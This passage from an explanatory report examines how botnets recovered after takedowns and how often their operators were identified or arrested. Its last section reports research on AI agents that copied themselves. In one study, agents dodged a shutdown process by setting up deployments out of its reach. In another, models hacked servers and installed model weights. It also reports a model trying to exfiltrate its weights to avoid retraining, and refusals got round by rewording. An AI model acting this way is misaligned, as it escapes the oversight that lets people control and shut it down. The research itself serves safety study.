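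Gong described the domain purchases as a way to gain time for clean-up. FireEye had identified more than 100,000 infected computers and was still discussing with Microsoft, Verisign and others how to reach their owners when its control lapsed. Rustock, another botnet hosted at McColo, came back without a domain-generating algorithm. When a Swedish provider briefly reconnected McColo, Rustock's operators sent some of their bots to a server in Russia.

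McColo's disconnection had removed only the servers. The operators were free and still had their code, and the machines they had infected remained infected. Later operations went after more of these, and one operation also had to deal with the criminal groups that spread the malware for a fee.

### TrickBot after October 2020

*Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet* (Bajak, 2020) reports that TrickBot, the malware that Emotet often installed, was running on more than a million computers in October 2020. Somebody had already attacked it twice. On 22 September, Intel 471, a security company that tracks botnets with imitation bots, noticed that TrickBot's servers were sending out a false settings file. The file replaced the command server's address with that of the bot's own machine, so each bot called itself. The operators restored the service several hours later, though they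 had very probably lost several thousand bots. The servers sent out false settings again on 1 October. The Washington Post later reported, citing four US officials, that US Cyber Command was behind an operation against TrickBot.

Microsoft announced its own action on 12 October, after a court allowed it to disable TrickBot servers in the United States. That day the operators were giving their bots a list of 50 server addresses, and Intel 471 found 19 of them working. Intel 471 saw no significant effect on the botnet.

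That changed within a week. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) counted 69 original servers and 59 that the operators had tried to add since, and reported that 120 of the 128 were down by 18 October. Most of the other eight were household devices, such as routers, that TrickBot had infected and was using as servers. Microsoft went back to court for each new batch of servers. It could find a server, settle the legal route and disable it in under three hours, and one hosting company acted within six minutes. TechTarget's *Microsoft* reports that Intel 471 now found that the newest TrickBot sample could not connect. This is compatible with Intel 471's earlier finding, which described the day of the announcement rather than the result of a week's pursuit.

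Microsoft wrote that the work had "always been about disrupting Trickbot's operations during peak election activity", and by that measure it could claim success in the US election of 3 November 2020. But the operators lost only servers. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, of the security company Check Point, tracked infections from 1 November 2020 and found continuous activity over about eleven months, with more than 140,000 victims in 149 countries. TrickBot was the most common malware in their rankings in May, June and September 2021. Eight of its server addresses had each been in use for at least five months, whereas a year earlier such a server might have lasted three hours, so efforts to shut the servers down had evidently slackened.

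Check Point sells protection against TrickBot, and its count covers only the infections its own systems detect, so subtracting 140,000 from a million doesn't measure the damage. The count does show that the operators were infecting new machines on a large scale. Several groups spread TrickBot for them, mostly by spam, and Intel 471 had predicted that these groups could replace lost bots fairly quickly. Even in October 2020, Microsoft saw the operators turn to a rival criminal group to deliver malware that TrickBot would normally have carried. In November 2021, TrickBot helped Emotet return.

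### GameOver Zeus after 2014

GameOver Zeus was a peer-to-peer botnet that stole bank log-ins, and it had no central server to seize. The law firm Hunton cites estimates of 500,000 to one million infected computers before the takedown. On 30 May 2014 the FBI, police in several other countries and a group of companies took over the whole network.

The Gameover Zeus botnet's traffic fell immediately, from 1,000–2,000 packets a minute to far below 500 that Friday and to the low hundreds or nearly zero on Saturday, according to SC Magazine's account of a chart published by Poland's computer emergency team. In July the government told the court that all or nearly all of the active bots were communicating only with its substitute server, as Help Net Security's *DoJ provides update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker disruption* reports. CRN's *DOJ* gives the number of infected systems as 200,407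 in early June and 137,863 on 7 July, a fall of 31 per cent.

The revival began on 10 July, 41 days after the takeover, when Krebs on Security (2014) reported spam carrying a new version of the malware. Another botnet, Cutwail, sent the spam. The takedown team had been surprised that the operators had not fought back sooner. The defenders still controlled the old network, so the new version started with no infected machines.

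Arbor Networks, a security company, measured this growth with a series of sinkholes in the second half of July. One recorded 429 victims. After a large Cutwail campaign the next recorded 8,494, and the last recorded 6,173, a drop Arbor attributed to people cleaning their machines. Arbor saw 12,353 addresses in all, according to Security Affairs. Even if each address was a separate computer, the new botnet would have been about 2.5 per cent of the size of the old one.

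It is uncertain whether the same people were responsible. The malware was based on Zeus, an older program whose source code had leaked in 2011, as Shadowserver notes, so other criminals could have built something similar. The security company PhishLabs, cited in Softpedia's *Gameover Zeus Botnet May See a Second Take Down*, linked people currently or formerly involved in GameOver Zeus to Dyre, another banking malware program. The Dyre campaign had probably started by mid-June, two weeks after the takeover. Ladutska and colleagues describe TrickBot, which appeared in 2016, as Dyre's successor, with much code in common. Each of these two links rests on one company's judgement. If both are right, some of the skills behind GameOver Zeus reached TrickBot, the botnet that Microsoft fought in 2020.

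| Botnet | What defenders took | First return | Size before | Size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srizbi, November 2008 | Servers; domain names for two weeks | 14 days | Over 450,000 addresses | About 100,000 machines could connect, for 13 hours |
| TrickBot, October 2020 | Servers | Under two weeks after it stopped connecting | Over 1 million computers | Over 140,000 victims in about 11 months |
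| GameOver Zeus, May 2014 | The whole network of bots | 41 days, as a new botnet | 500,000 to 1 million computers | 12,353 addresses in late July 2014 |

The operators of all three botnets tried to come back within six weeks. Srizbi's operators could have recovered their old machines with five domain names, but the people behind the new GameOver Zeus had to infect every machine again, as Emotet's operators did in 2021.

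### Measuring what a takedown missed

Individual cases are a poor guide to how takedowns usually end, because news reports favour the dramatic ones. In *Beheading Hydras* (2013), Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues developed a method for testing any takedown that relied on domain names, and applied it to three that Microsoft had pursued in court.

The researchers started from the domain names listed in the court order. Using a large North American internet provider's record of which names its customers looked up and which addresses came back, they found every address the listed names had pointed to in the week before the takedown, then every other name that had pointed to those addresses. These other names might belong to the same botnet, because criminals change names often but reuse servers. The researchers removed popular websites and known sinkholes, then marked the names that known malware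 contacted and those that a scoring system rated as probably malicious.

Nadji and colleagues measured success by taking the median number of daily lookups for a group of suspicious names, over fourteen days around the takedown, and dividing it by the median for the names the defenders had blocked. A ratio of one or less means the defenders had already captured at least as much traffic as the suspicious group received, while a ratio of five means the suspicious names were drawing five times as much as the blocked ones. The lookup figures in the table below are calculated from the published ratios and differences, and cover only that provider's customers.

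| Takedown | Lookups per day to blocked names | Ratio for names that known malware contacted | Ratio for names with a bad reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, September 2011 | About 4,600 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Zeus, March 2012 | About 562,000 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 3322.org, September 2012 | About 32,000 | 13.8 | 19.0 |

The reputation column probably overstates the failures. A malicious domain on a shared server may belong to a different criminal, and the researchers had no definitive list of each botnet's domains. Much of the excess for Kelihos, a spam botnet, came from one malicious domain that they could not tie to the botnet. The malware column is more reliable, and by that measure defenders clearly missed most of the traffic in one of the three cases.

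That case was 3322.org, a domain under which criminals kept the names for the Nitol botnet. Microsoft took over the server that answered lookups for the entire domain, redirected the names it considered malicious, and kept answering for the rest. According to Nadji and colleagues, some of those remaining names were very likely malicious, so Microsoft was providing them with a business-grade lookup service.

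In the Zeus operation, Microsoft began redirecting domain names before the date in the court order and included names the order did not list. Traffic to another organisation's sinkhole dropped at the same time, which suggests that two groups of defenders were competing for the same names.

A fourteen-day window cannot detect a botnet that returns later. Nadji and colleagues judged the Kelihos takedown largely a success, although new variants soon appeared. They had also run Kelihos samples in a laboratory and blocked the malware's servers to see what it would try next. It switched to a peer-to-peer channel, which they suspected helped it recover. In November 2013, Lemos reported in *Botnets Keep Springing Back to Life After Takedowns, Damballa CTO Says* that Kelihos, Zeus and Citadel, another botnet used for bank theft, had all returned after takedowns. Antonakakis wrote in the notice for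 *Revisiting Takedowns*, a discussion at a USENIX security conference, that only a handful of operations could be objectively evaluated and judged successful.

Much of the disagreement over whether takedowns work comes from measuring success differently. Microsoft wanted to keep TrickBot quiet for a few weeks before an election. The US government measured the GameOver Zeus takedown by the number of bots cut off and the fall in infections. Check Point counted new victims, so a takedown could fail by its measure even if the botnet had lost all its original machines. None of these measures covers the state of victims' computers years later, after the operators have lost interest.

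### Conficker after six years

Conficker is a good case for studying clean-up because its author had abandoned it. The size of a botnet that criminals still update depends on their work as well as the clean-up, whereas a fall in Conficker's count mostly meant that people were cleaning or discarding their machines. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used the Conficker Working Group's sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how fast this happened and whether national clean-up programmes sped it up.

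The logs held about 178 million different addresses a year from 241 countries and territories. The researchers chose 62 countries, starting with the members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and the rest of the European Union, then adding others with many Conficker or spam bots. They left out India, where providers appeared to put many customers behind shared addresses, and Malaysia, whose counts fluctuated for months, probably because the country was filtering the traffic.

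To turn addresses into infection rates, the researchers counted the different addresses in each hour and averaged the counts. A weekly total would have made Germany look much worse, because German providers typically gave customers a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer might keep one for months. The hourly count misses every bot that did not call in during that hour, but it does so in much the same way each year, so the trend is still usable. The researchers also removed the 10% of weeks furthest from the median of the surrounding two months, because a sudden drop followed by a full recovery almost always meant that a sinkhole had failed. Finally, they divided by the number of broadband subscribers in the country.

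They then fitted a curve to each country. The first part describes growth that slows as the worm runs out of vulnerable machines. The second describes decline by a fixed percentage a week:

bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − t_P))

H is the number of bots at the peak, t_P is the week of the peak, and γ is the rate of decline. The curves explained at least 95 per cent of the variation in every country.

In most countries, infections peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after defenders blocked the worm's domain names. The worm kept spreading without its author until few vulnerable machines were left. At the peak, the share of broadband subscribers infected ranged from 0.01 per cent to more than 1 per cent, depending on the country.

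At the median rate of decline, 0.009 a week, about 63 per cent of the infected machines remain after a year (e^(−0.009 × 52)), a loss of 37 per cent. The number of infected machines fell by 23 per cent a year in the slowest countries and by more than half in the fastest. GameOver Zeus lost nearly a third of its bots in the first month, but that was when publicity was greatest and the machines easiest to clean were still infected.

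Nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker when the Delft team published its results, more than six years after the outbreak. At the median rate of decline, a million infections would take about ten years to fall to ten thousand. It may well take longer, since the last infected machines are likely to be the ones nobody looks after. The researchers suggested that some may be forgotten computers built into other equipment.

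Old botnets often leave such traces. One example is Waledac, the spam program that Conficker E had installed. eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* reports that after a 2010 operation against Waledac, researchers were still intercepting 80,000 to 150,000 requests that looked like its traffic.

### The national clean-up centres

Several governments had tried to get infected computers cleaned up faster. Their national centres collected the computers' addresses from sinkholes and passed them to internet providers, who were supposed to warn their customers. Germany's centre, launched in 2010, also ran a call centre and a website with free removal tools. Australia, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had similar schemes, and Finland had warned infected customers since 2005.

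Asghari and colleagues compared countries with and without a national anti-botnet centre and found that the centres had no visible effect on how fast countries cleaned up Conficker. If the centres had made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one the study measured would arise by chance about 54 per cent of the time.

The test compares only a handful of countries with more than fifty others, so it could easily miss a modest benefit. Staff in Germany told the researchers that most of the country's work against Conficker came before the centre opened. In the Netherlands, consumer internet providers' share of infections fell from 72 per cent in 2010 to 37 per cent in 2013, so their customers were cleaning up faster than everyone else. The Dutch scheme could be the reason, though the researchers did not test this.

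The centres were probably looking in the right place, since they worked mainly with consumer providers, whose networks held most of the Conficker bots in these countries. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands also said that their centres had sent the providers Conficker data. The providers may have ignored it because the botnet no longer had an operator and contacting customers costs money. Successful sinkholing could therefore have slowed the clean-up.

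Two North American internet providers that saw the Delft team's results had warned their customers about Conficker. Some customers repeatedly ignored the warnings, and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. Licensing rules kept the providers from handing out removal tools, so they had to send people to various websites. Both providers had low infection peaks, which the team took as a sign that the warnings helped, but two companies that volunteered comments are not a fair sample.

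National circumstances explained much more than the centres did. Rates of unlicensed software and the development of computing and internet access accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in countries' peaks, after allowing for how many people used the vulnerable versions of Windows. Peaks were about 5.5 times as high in countries with high rates of unlicensed software as in those with low rates, and about 2.2 times as high in countries with poorly developed computing and internet access as in well-developed ones. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates for fear of losing their software, so they receive neither the fix for the flaw nor Microsoft's removal tool. This mechanism is plausible, but correlations between countries cannot establish how much a particular policy would achieve.

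Many machines probably stayed infected until their owners replaced them. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so its victims were less likely than other users to upgrade.

Some members of the working group told the Rendon Group that complete clean-up may never have been realistic, and the Delft figures support this view.

### Two infections at one address

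To test whether a machine with an abandoned worm is harmless, Asghari and colleagues compared the Conficker logs with those of the GameOver Zeus sinkhole. Over six weeks at the end of 2014, about 1.9 million addresses contacted the GameOver Zeus sinkhole and 12 million contacted the Conficker one. About 284,000 addresses appeared in both, so by this count 15 per cent of the GameOver Zeus bots also had Conficker.

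Shared and changing addresses distort the comparison, making the overlap look larger in some cases and smaller in others. When the researchers compared the lists day by day, the overlap fell to 6 per cent. They still considered this high, because both programs infected only a small share of broadband subscribers. Independent lists of malicious addresses typically overlap by less than 1 per cent.

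The overlap means that a list of old infections is also a list of computers where newer malware is likely to be found. It does not establish that Conficker let GameOver Zeus in, since both could have reached the machine because it had no updates or antivirus software, which Conficker disabled. Asghari and colleagues recommended that internet providers commit to acting on lists of old infections even when the botnet is dead, and that governments consider paying to keep the sinkholes running. They also recommended automatic updates for everyone, including people with unlicensed Windows, because these reach owners who never read warnings.

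### Why some operators choose a harder design

An operator who loses a central server or a domain name has a reason to spread the command system over many machines, as in a peer-to-peer botnet, or to move it somewhere that no company or court can reach.

Botnet operators can keep their domain names out of defenders' reach by using a blockchain instead of a registry. A blockchain is a record that many computers hold copies of, and in systems such as EmerDNS it lists domain names and their addresses. Only the holder of the right key can change an entry, so defenders can't ask a registry to change it or invoke a contract to force the change. If police seize the server, the operator can point the entry to a new one.

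TrickBot had a fallback name on EmerDNS, and its bots could also reach their servers through Tor, a network that hides where a server is. On 12 October 2020, the day Microsoft announced its action against TrickBot, Intel 471 looked up the EmerDNS name and found that it pointed to an address that had served as a TrickBot controller in 2019. The operators evidently still controlled the name while Microsoft was having their ordinary servers switched off.

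Intel 471 concluded that disabling the servers would have little effect beyond the short term. TrickBot did survive, but the published evidence doesn't establish that it survived because of its EmerDNS name. The well-documented part of its recovery is a year of new infections, which an operator with an ordinary server could also have achieved. The name also had a drawback for the operators, because anyone could look up where it pointed, so defenders could use it to find a server even though they couldn't remove the entry.

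GameOver Zeus's peer-to-peer network did not prevent the takeover in 2014. According to Sophos, the version that appeared that July replaced this network with a central server and a domain generation algorithm. The new design was easier to build, but it let Arbor Networks register domain names and count the new bots within days.

By 2013, takedowns had not pushed most botnet operators to adopt designs that were harder to disable. Nadji and colleagues examined 45 active botnets that April and found that only three had a backup that generated domain names or used a peer-to-peer network. Another 17 could fall back on a fixed list of other domain names, and 25 had no backup. The researchers concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of the 45 by acting on domain names alone.

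Operators often had easier ways to recover than designing a botnet that was harder to take down. Those who lost their servers at McColo found other hosting companies, and spam eventually returned to its earlier level. The operators of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, got their domain names back by bribing a registrar. Srizbi's operators only had to wait until FireEye stopped paying. A harder design takes programming time and is more difficult to manage, so it makes sense mainly for operators who expect defenders to keep coming back.

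## Were the authors ever identified, and how much did that matter?

Operators who stayed free could rebuild, as TrickBot's and Emotet's did, so it matters whether anyone found out who they were. Police watched Emotet's operators at work and searched a suspect's premises. The common claim that defenders beat Conficker and Emotet while the authors stayed unidentified is therefore only half right for Emotet, though it is nearly right for Conficker. The claim is also vague, because people use "identified" to mean tracing a machine, tracing the infrastructure behind it, naming a person, or bringing that person to court.

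### From an address to a defendant

Tracing a machine means matching an internet address to a computer and its owner. In a botnet, that owner is usually another victim. According to the Justice Department, even the servers that handed out Emotet's installation files typically belonged to victims.

Investigators trace a botnet's infrastructure by following traffic past the infected machines to the servers that the operators rent. They can then seize the servers, but they may still know very little about the people. In January 2021 Dutch prosecutors knew where Emotet's main servers were. But they described its operators only as a Russian-speaking organisation in eastern Europe, according to Claims Journal's *Cybercops Derail Malware Botnet, FBI Makes Ransomware Arrest* (2021).

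To name a person, investigators have to connect an online nickname to a legal identity. US prosecutors accuse Jacob Butler, a 23-year-old from Ottawa known online as "Dort", of running KimWolf, a botnet that infected more than a million devices, such as digital photo frames and web cameras. Its operators rented out the devices to flood websites with traffic. Prosecutors say they linked Butler to the botnet through IP addresses, account details, payment records and chat messages, according to Alaska Native News' *Canadian man arrested by international authorities, charged with administrating KimWolf DDoS botnet* (2026). They obtained these records through legal process, a power that security companies and volunteers lack. Even without that power, the journalist Brian Krebs publicly identified Butler before the authorities did, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin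 arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026).

Prosecutors can bring a suspect to court only if police can reach him. The United States charged Butler in secret on 10 April 2026, and Canadian police arrested him on 21 May under an extradition warrant. He faces one count of aiding and abetting computer intrusion, which prosecutors have yet to prove.

The authorities seized KimWolf's command servers in March, before they charged anyone. They probably had suspects by then, since police in Canada and Germany acted against individuals on the same day (Alaska Native News, *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets for attacks targeting victims worldwide*, 2026). But the seizure warrants covered domain names and servers, so the operation did not depend on a prosecution.

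### Who wrote Conficker?

Conficker A checked for a Ukrainian keyboard and did not infect computers that had one. The Rendon Group reported that some analysts therefore suspected an author in Ukraine, or with ties to it, who wanted to avoid breaking local laws. The second version dropped the check. The check is weak evidence on its own, because anyone could have added a few lines of code to point investigators at Ukraine.

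The author also kept up with cryptography. Conficker B used MD6, a hash function that its designers had published on 15 October 2008, less than eleven weeks before the release of that version of the worm. Some people took this kind of skill as a sign that a criminal organisation or a government was responsible, but the Rendon Group found little public evidence that it was a government.

A more concrete clue was trafficconverter.biz, the fixed address from which Conficker A tried to download fake antivirus software. The site belonged to a business that paid others to spread such software, so the worm's author was probably one of its partners or closely connected to it. The address alone was not enough to identify anyone. In 2010, more than a year after Microsoft offered a $250,000 reward, the Rendon Group reported that nobody had publicly identified the author.

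In June 2011 US and Ukrainian authorities moved against a ring that had taken about $72 million from victims of fake antivirus software. Ukraine's security service said the ring had used Conficker. A US court later gave a four-year prison sentence to a Swede who had processed the ring's card payments. The ring may have been a customer that used Conficker without having written it, since Conficker E had installed another group's malware in 2009. These events are still sometimes described as the arrest of Conficker's authors.

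The claim that investigators found Conficker's authors rests mainly on the reporting of Mark Bowden, a journalist who wrote a book about the worm. In 2019 he described in The New York Times a December 2015 article from a journal that a US government working group publishes for readers with security clearances. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) summarises his account. The journal article made a strong case that cybercriminals had created Conficker, and Bowden wrote that most experts now blamed Ukrainian criminals, though "some experts still disagree". Bekker also mentions Ukrainians and a Swede who were charged in the case.

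The sentence against the Swede and the worm's code confirm that the ring existed and that Conficker tried to install fake antivirus software. The claim that members of the ring wrote the worm rests on a newspaper's report of a journal article that few people have read, and no public record shows a court convicting anyone of writing Conficker. Bowden's account is plausible and fits the keyboard check and the download address, but it is weaker evidence than if US investigators had publicly named the culprits and proved their case.

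Bowden also suggested that the author abandoned the botnet because its growth had alarmed security experts worldwide and it had become "too hot to use". If he is right, publicity helped the defenders, and they could create it without identifying the author. This explanation fits the author's silence after May 2009, but it is a guess, because the author has never publicly explained his motives.

The investigation had little effect on the infected machines. The ring's members faced police two years after registries began blocking the worm's domain names, and by then the author had stopped sending updates. In 2019 Bekker estimated that up to 500,000 unpatched computers might still be under the worm's control.

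### Emotet and a suspect called Odd

Several news outlets reported that Ukrainian police arrested two people over Emotet in January 2021. The Record's *Global operation takes down part of Emotet, world's most dangerous malware* reported that the police had announced the arrests and that the two faced up to twelve years in prison. But Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian cyberpolice dismantles international hacking scheme* reported that the police had identified the two and had not said whether they were under arrest, only that "measures are being taken to detain them". Duo's *Authorities Take Down Emotet Botnet* reported that officials had announced neither arrests nor names.

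Krebs on Security (2021) quoted the police as saying that the two Ukrainians had kept Emotet's infrastructure running smoothly, and cited unnamed sources who spoke of several arrests in Europe. Those sources may have been right, but the official statement supports only the claim that police had identified two people. The searches gave the German investigators only one suspect, which also fits poorly with two arrests. The Ukrainians seem to have been maintenance staff, and Krebs on Security noted that most observers believed the core group was in Russia.

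Police were still looking for Emotet's leader in 2024. That May, the forces running Operation Endgame, an international campaign against malware that gives other criminals a way into networks, published a video appeal about a man known as "Odd". According to The Hacker News' *Authorities Ramp Up Efforts to Capture the Mastermind Behind Emotet* (2024), police listed seven other aliases, including Aron, Mors and Veron, and asked who he was working with and what his "current product" was. They evidently thought he was still in business. Dark Reading's *Europol's Hunt Begins for Emotet Malware Mastermind* (2024) called him Emotet's developer, so it is unclear whether he wrote the malware, ran the organisation or did both.

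In the same appeal, Germany's BKA named eight suspects linked to TrickBot and SmokeLoader, but investigators had only nicknames for Emotet's leader, more than three years after taking over his servers. There has been no sign since then that police have identified Odd, or that anyone has stood trial for running Emotet.

Emotet had already been quiet for a year when police published the video. Its leader was free both when it came back in 2021 and when it later fell silent. His freedom made a return possible, but other factors, such as Microsoft's blocking of macros, helped determine whether the business was still profitable.

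### Named but out of reach

US prosecutors named Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian, as the leader of the GameOver Zeus group on 2 June 2014, when they announced the takeover of the network. The FBI later offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest. He has not been arrested and is believed to be in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens. The new version of the botnet appeared in July 2014. Nobody has shown that Bogachev was behind it, but naming him did not deter whoever released it.

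In May 2025 US prosecutors charged Rustam Gallyamov, a Russian living in Moscow, with leading the group that developed and ran Qakbot. They alleged that he and his associates had carried on after the FBI's August 2023 operation with a new method, flooding a company's employees with unwanted email and then posing as IT staff who could stop it. Riehle (2025) reports in *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* that police in several countries also acted against Qakbot's servers again in May 2025. In the same operation they targeted TrickBot and Bumblebee, which they had already acted against a year earlier.

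Charging Gallyamov did allow prosecutors to try to confiscate more than $24 million of his cryptocurrency. Publishing a suspect's name also makes it risky for them to travel. According to heise online's *BKA cybercrime situation*, the BKA treats naming suspects as a separate strategy alongside prosecution, seizing funds and disabling servers, and hopes it will ruin their reputations among other criminals.

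There is some evidence that naming suspects unsettles cybercriminals. The Hacker News reported that after the 2024 appeal, a moderator on a Russian-language crime forum shared the eight names and urged others to check their servers, while members speculated about an informer. But TrickBot's servers were among the police's targets again a year later. In May 2025, Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* reported 37 identified suspects and 20 international arrest warrants. How useful the warrants are depends on how willing the suspects' home countries are to act on them.

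Names have also tended to arrive long after defenders acted:

| Botnet | First major action against it | Official naming of a suspected leader | In custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | February 2009 | None | Nobody for writing the worm, as far as the public record shows |
| GameOver Zeus | May 2014 | June 2014 | No |
| TrickBot | September 2020 | May 2025 | No |
| Emotet | January 2021 | None; appeal with aliases in 2024 | No |
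| Qakbot | August 2023 | May 2025 | No |
| KimWolf | March 2026 | May 2026 | Yes, in Canada |

The TrickBot entry refers to Vitaly Kovalev, whom the BKA named as the gang's leader, "Stern", according to BleepingComputer. German police took about as long to name the suspected head of the ransomware gangs GandCrab and REvil. They did so in 2026, for attacks committed between 2019 and 2021, according to Krebs on Security (2026). If defenders had waited for a name in these cases, the botnets would have run undisturbed for years.

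### Does catching people stop a botnet from returning?

Defenders counted Torpig's bots, blocked Conficker's domains and removed Emotet without knowing who led them. Identifying the leaders matters mostly for what happens afterwards. John Fokker, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator, told CyberScoop after the Emotet operation that success often depends less on seizing servers than on imprisoning the leaders for a long time.

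The Kelihos spam botnet supports his view. It came back after takedowns in 2011 and 2012, when its operator stayed free. In April 2017, Spanish police arrested the operator, a Russian named Peter Levashov, while he was visiting Barcelona, and the FBI redirected his bots to its own servers. He later pleaded guilty in the United States, and no comparable return of Kelihos is on record. The arrest and the technical operation happened together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But the arrest is the more likely explanation, because earlier technical operations had not lasted. The arrest also took some luck, since Spain could not have arrested Levashov in Russia.

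Operators who aren't arrested tend to carry on, as those of StealC, a program that steals passwords, did in 2026. Police acted against StealC in June and had to do so again in November, when they took 102 of its servers, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026). In the meantime, the operators had moved some of their servers to a host that ignored complaints. Police announced no arrests in November either, according to Network Security Magazine's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC Servers, Seizes 6.4M*.

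An arrest helps less when an organisation can do without the person. Tweakers' *Leider van Zeus- en IcedID-malwarebendes is veroordeeld tot 18 jaar cel* describes a Ukrainian whom US authorities charged in 2014 as a leader of a gang using Zeus. While wanted, he played an important part in the group behind IcedID, another malware program, from 2018 to 2021. Swiss police arrested him in 2022, and a US court sentenced him to eighteen years. Riehle (2024), in *Operation Endgame Takes Down Droppers*, reports that police still had to shut down IcedID's servers in May 2024. The Ukrainian seems to have left the IcedID group before his arrest, so his case is a poor test of what arresting a current leader would do. But the group survived losing him, and being wanted had not kept him from returning to malware crime.

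A program's author may also be a different person from its users. In September 2026 a Zurich court sentenced a Ukrainian developer to twelve years and nine months for his part in ransomware attacks. The judge found that he had written the malware and passed it on to instigators who remain unknown, according to Swissinfo's *Ukrainian hacker jailed in Switzerland over ransomware attacks*. The judgement is open to appeal. If it stands, the court will have punished the author but not the people who chose the victims.

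Mirai is the strongest evidence that identifying a botnet's authors doesn't always prevent its return. The malware took over cameras and routers by trying their factory-set passwords. In September 2016 one of its three American authors, Paras Jha, published the source code under a pseudonym. Anyone could then build a botnet with it, and having a copy was no longer evidence of having written it. In October other people used it against Dyn, a company that answered domain name lookups, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours.

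The FBI identified all three of Mirai's authors, who pleaded guilty in 2017. A court sentenced them to five years of probation and 2,500 hours of community service, partly because they had helped the FBI with other cases. The case fully succeeded by the standard of the four degrees of attribution, but it had no effect on the people who had already copied the code. Aisuru, which descends from Mirai, was one of four botnets, including KimWolf, whose servers US authorities seized in March 2026. Together, the four had infected more than three million devices.

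## Have AI agents spread or regrouped on their own, and what did they depend on?

An AI agent is harder to copy than Mirai, which was small enough to run on hijacked cameras and routers. The agent relies on a language model to choose its actions, and the model's weights (the numbers set during training) can fill more than a hundred gigabytes. Running the model usually takes a graphics processor (GPU) with a large memory. The agent also needs a harness, a much smaller program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results.

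An agent that carries its own weights has to use either an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or stolen weights, and each copy needs a powerful machine. An agent can instead run on almost any computer and send requests to a model hosted on a provider's servers, but the provider receives every request and can refuse to answer.

### Agents told to stay running

An agent that can copy itself may not try to. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would try at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of computers managed together, and was instructed to keep that service available. An automated process kept shutting down instances of the service to free resources. The agent could start more instances in the same place, where the process would also shut them down, or set up a separate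 deployment that the process could not reach.

Of the 21 model settings the researchers tried, 18 started at least one new instance in some trials, but only 7 set up the separate deployment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70 per cent of trials, followed by DeepSeek-V3 in 50 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in only 20 per cent, but went beyond three instances in 80 per cent.

Nobody had mentioned copying to these agents, so the test shows that some models will start copies of themselves when this serves their task. But their instructions told them to "take appropriate measures" when instances disappeared, and they already had permission to manage the cluster. All the models were from 2024 or 2025.

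Researchers have rarely seen AI agents try to copy themselves without such a push. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests even as models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, against 0.5 per cent in the control condition.

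### From one server to the next

Air and colleagues, of Palisade Research, tested ability. They told an agent to break into a server and install a complete working copy of a model and its harness there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a question. In their published rates they left out runs in which the model refused the task, which makes a large difference for some models:

| Model | Weights it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
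|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

Claude and GPT are hosted models, and agents running on them had no access to their weights, so those agents installed the larger Qwen model instead. The figures for Claude and GPT therefore measure how well they can set up another developer's model on a hacked server. The Qwen models copied themselves, and the smaller one needed only a single data-centre GPU, which rents for one to two dollars an hour.

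Results improved quickly between versions. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs, and GPT-5 succeeded in none.

Refusals were inconsistent. The larger Qwen model refused 62 per cent of the time against the first server, never in 114 runs against the next, and 78 per cent of the time at the third step. Rewording the request could get around a refusal, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing.

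In a single demonstration, the researchers also started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada and left it alone. In 2 hours and 41 minutes it had copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next server. The researchers then stopped the experiment, while the last copy was still working. In more controlled tests with the larger Qwen model, copies succeeded in 9 per cent of runs at the second step and 6 per cent at the third, again excluding refusals.

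A population of copies grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one working successor before somebody removes it. Each copy therefore has to attack more than three suitable servers at a success rate of one in three, and about seventeen at 6 per cent.

The agent could easily find suitable servers in the experiment because the researchers had built them and told it where the target was. Each server had one easily exploited flaw, no firewall or intrusion detection, a GPU with enough memory, and log-in details stored where real websites rarely keep them. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are both vulnerable and powerful enough, a step they did not test.

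Moving the weights is another obstacle. The larger Qwen model is about 119 gigabytes, which would take about 16 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit a second and 13 hours over a home line that uploads at 20 megabits a second. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. One of them, Watkins, said it was "not currently feasible" for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to copy itself.

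In a minority of the successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the public model library, instead of copying them from the machine it was on, though nobody had suggested this. This moves less data out of the agent's current machine but makes the agent depend on continued access to the library.

### A worm that worked out its own attacks

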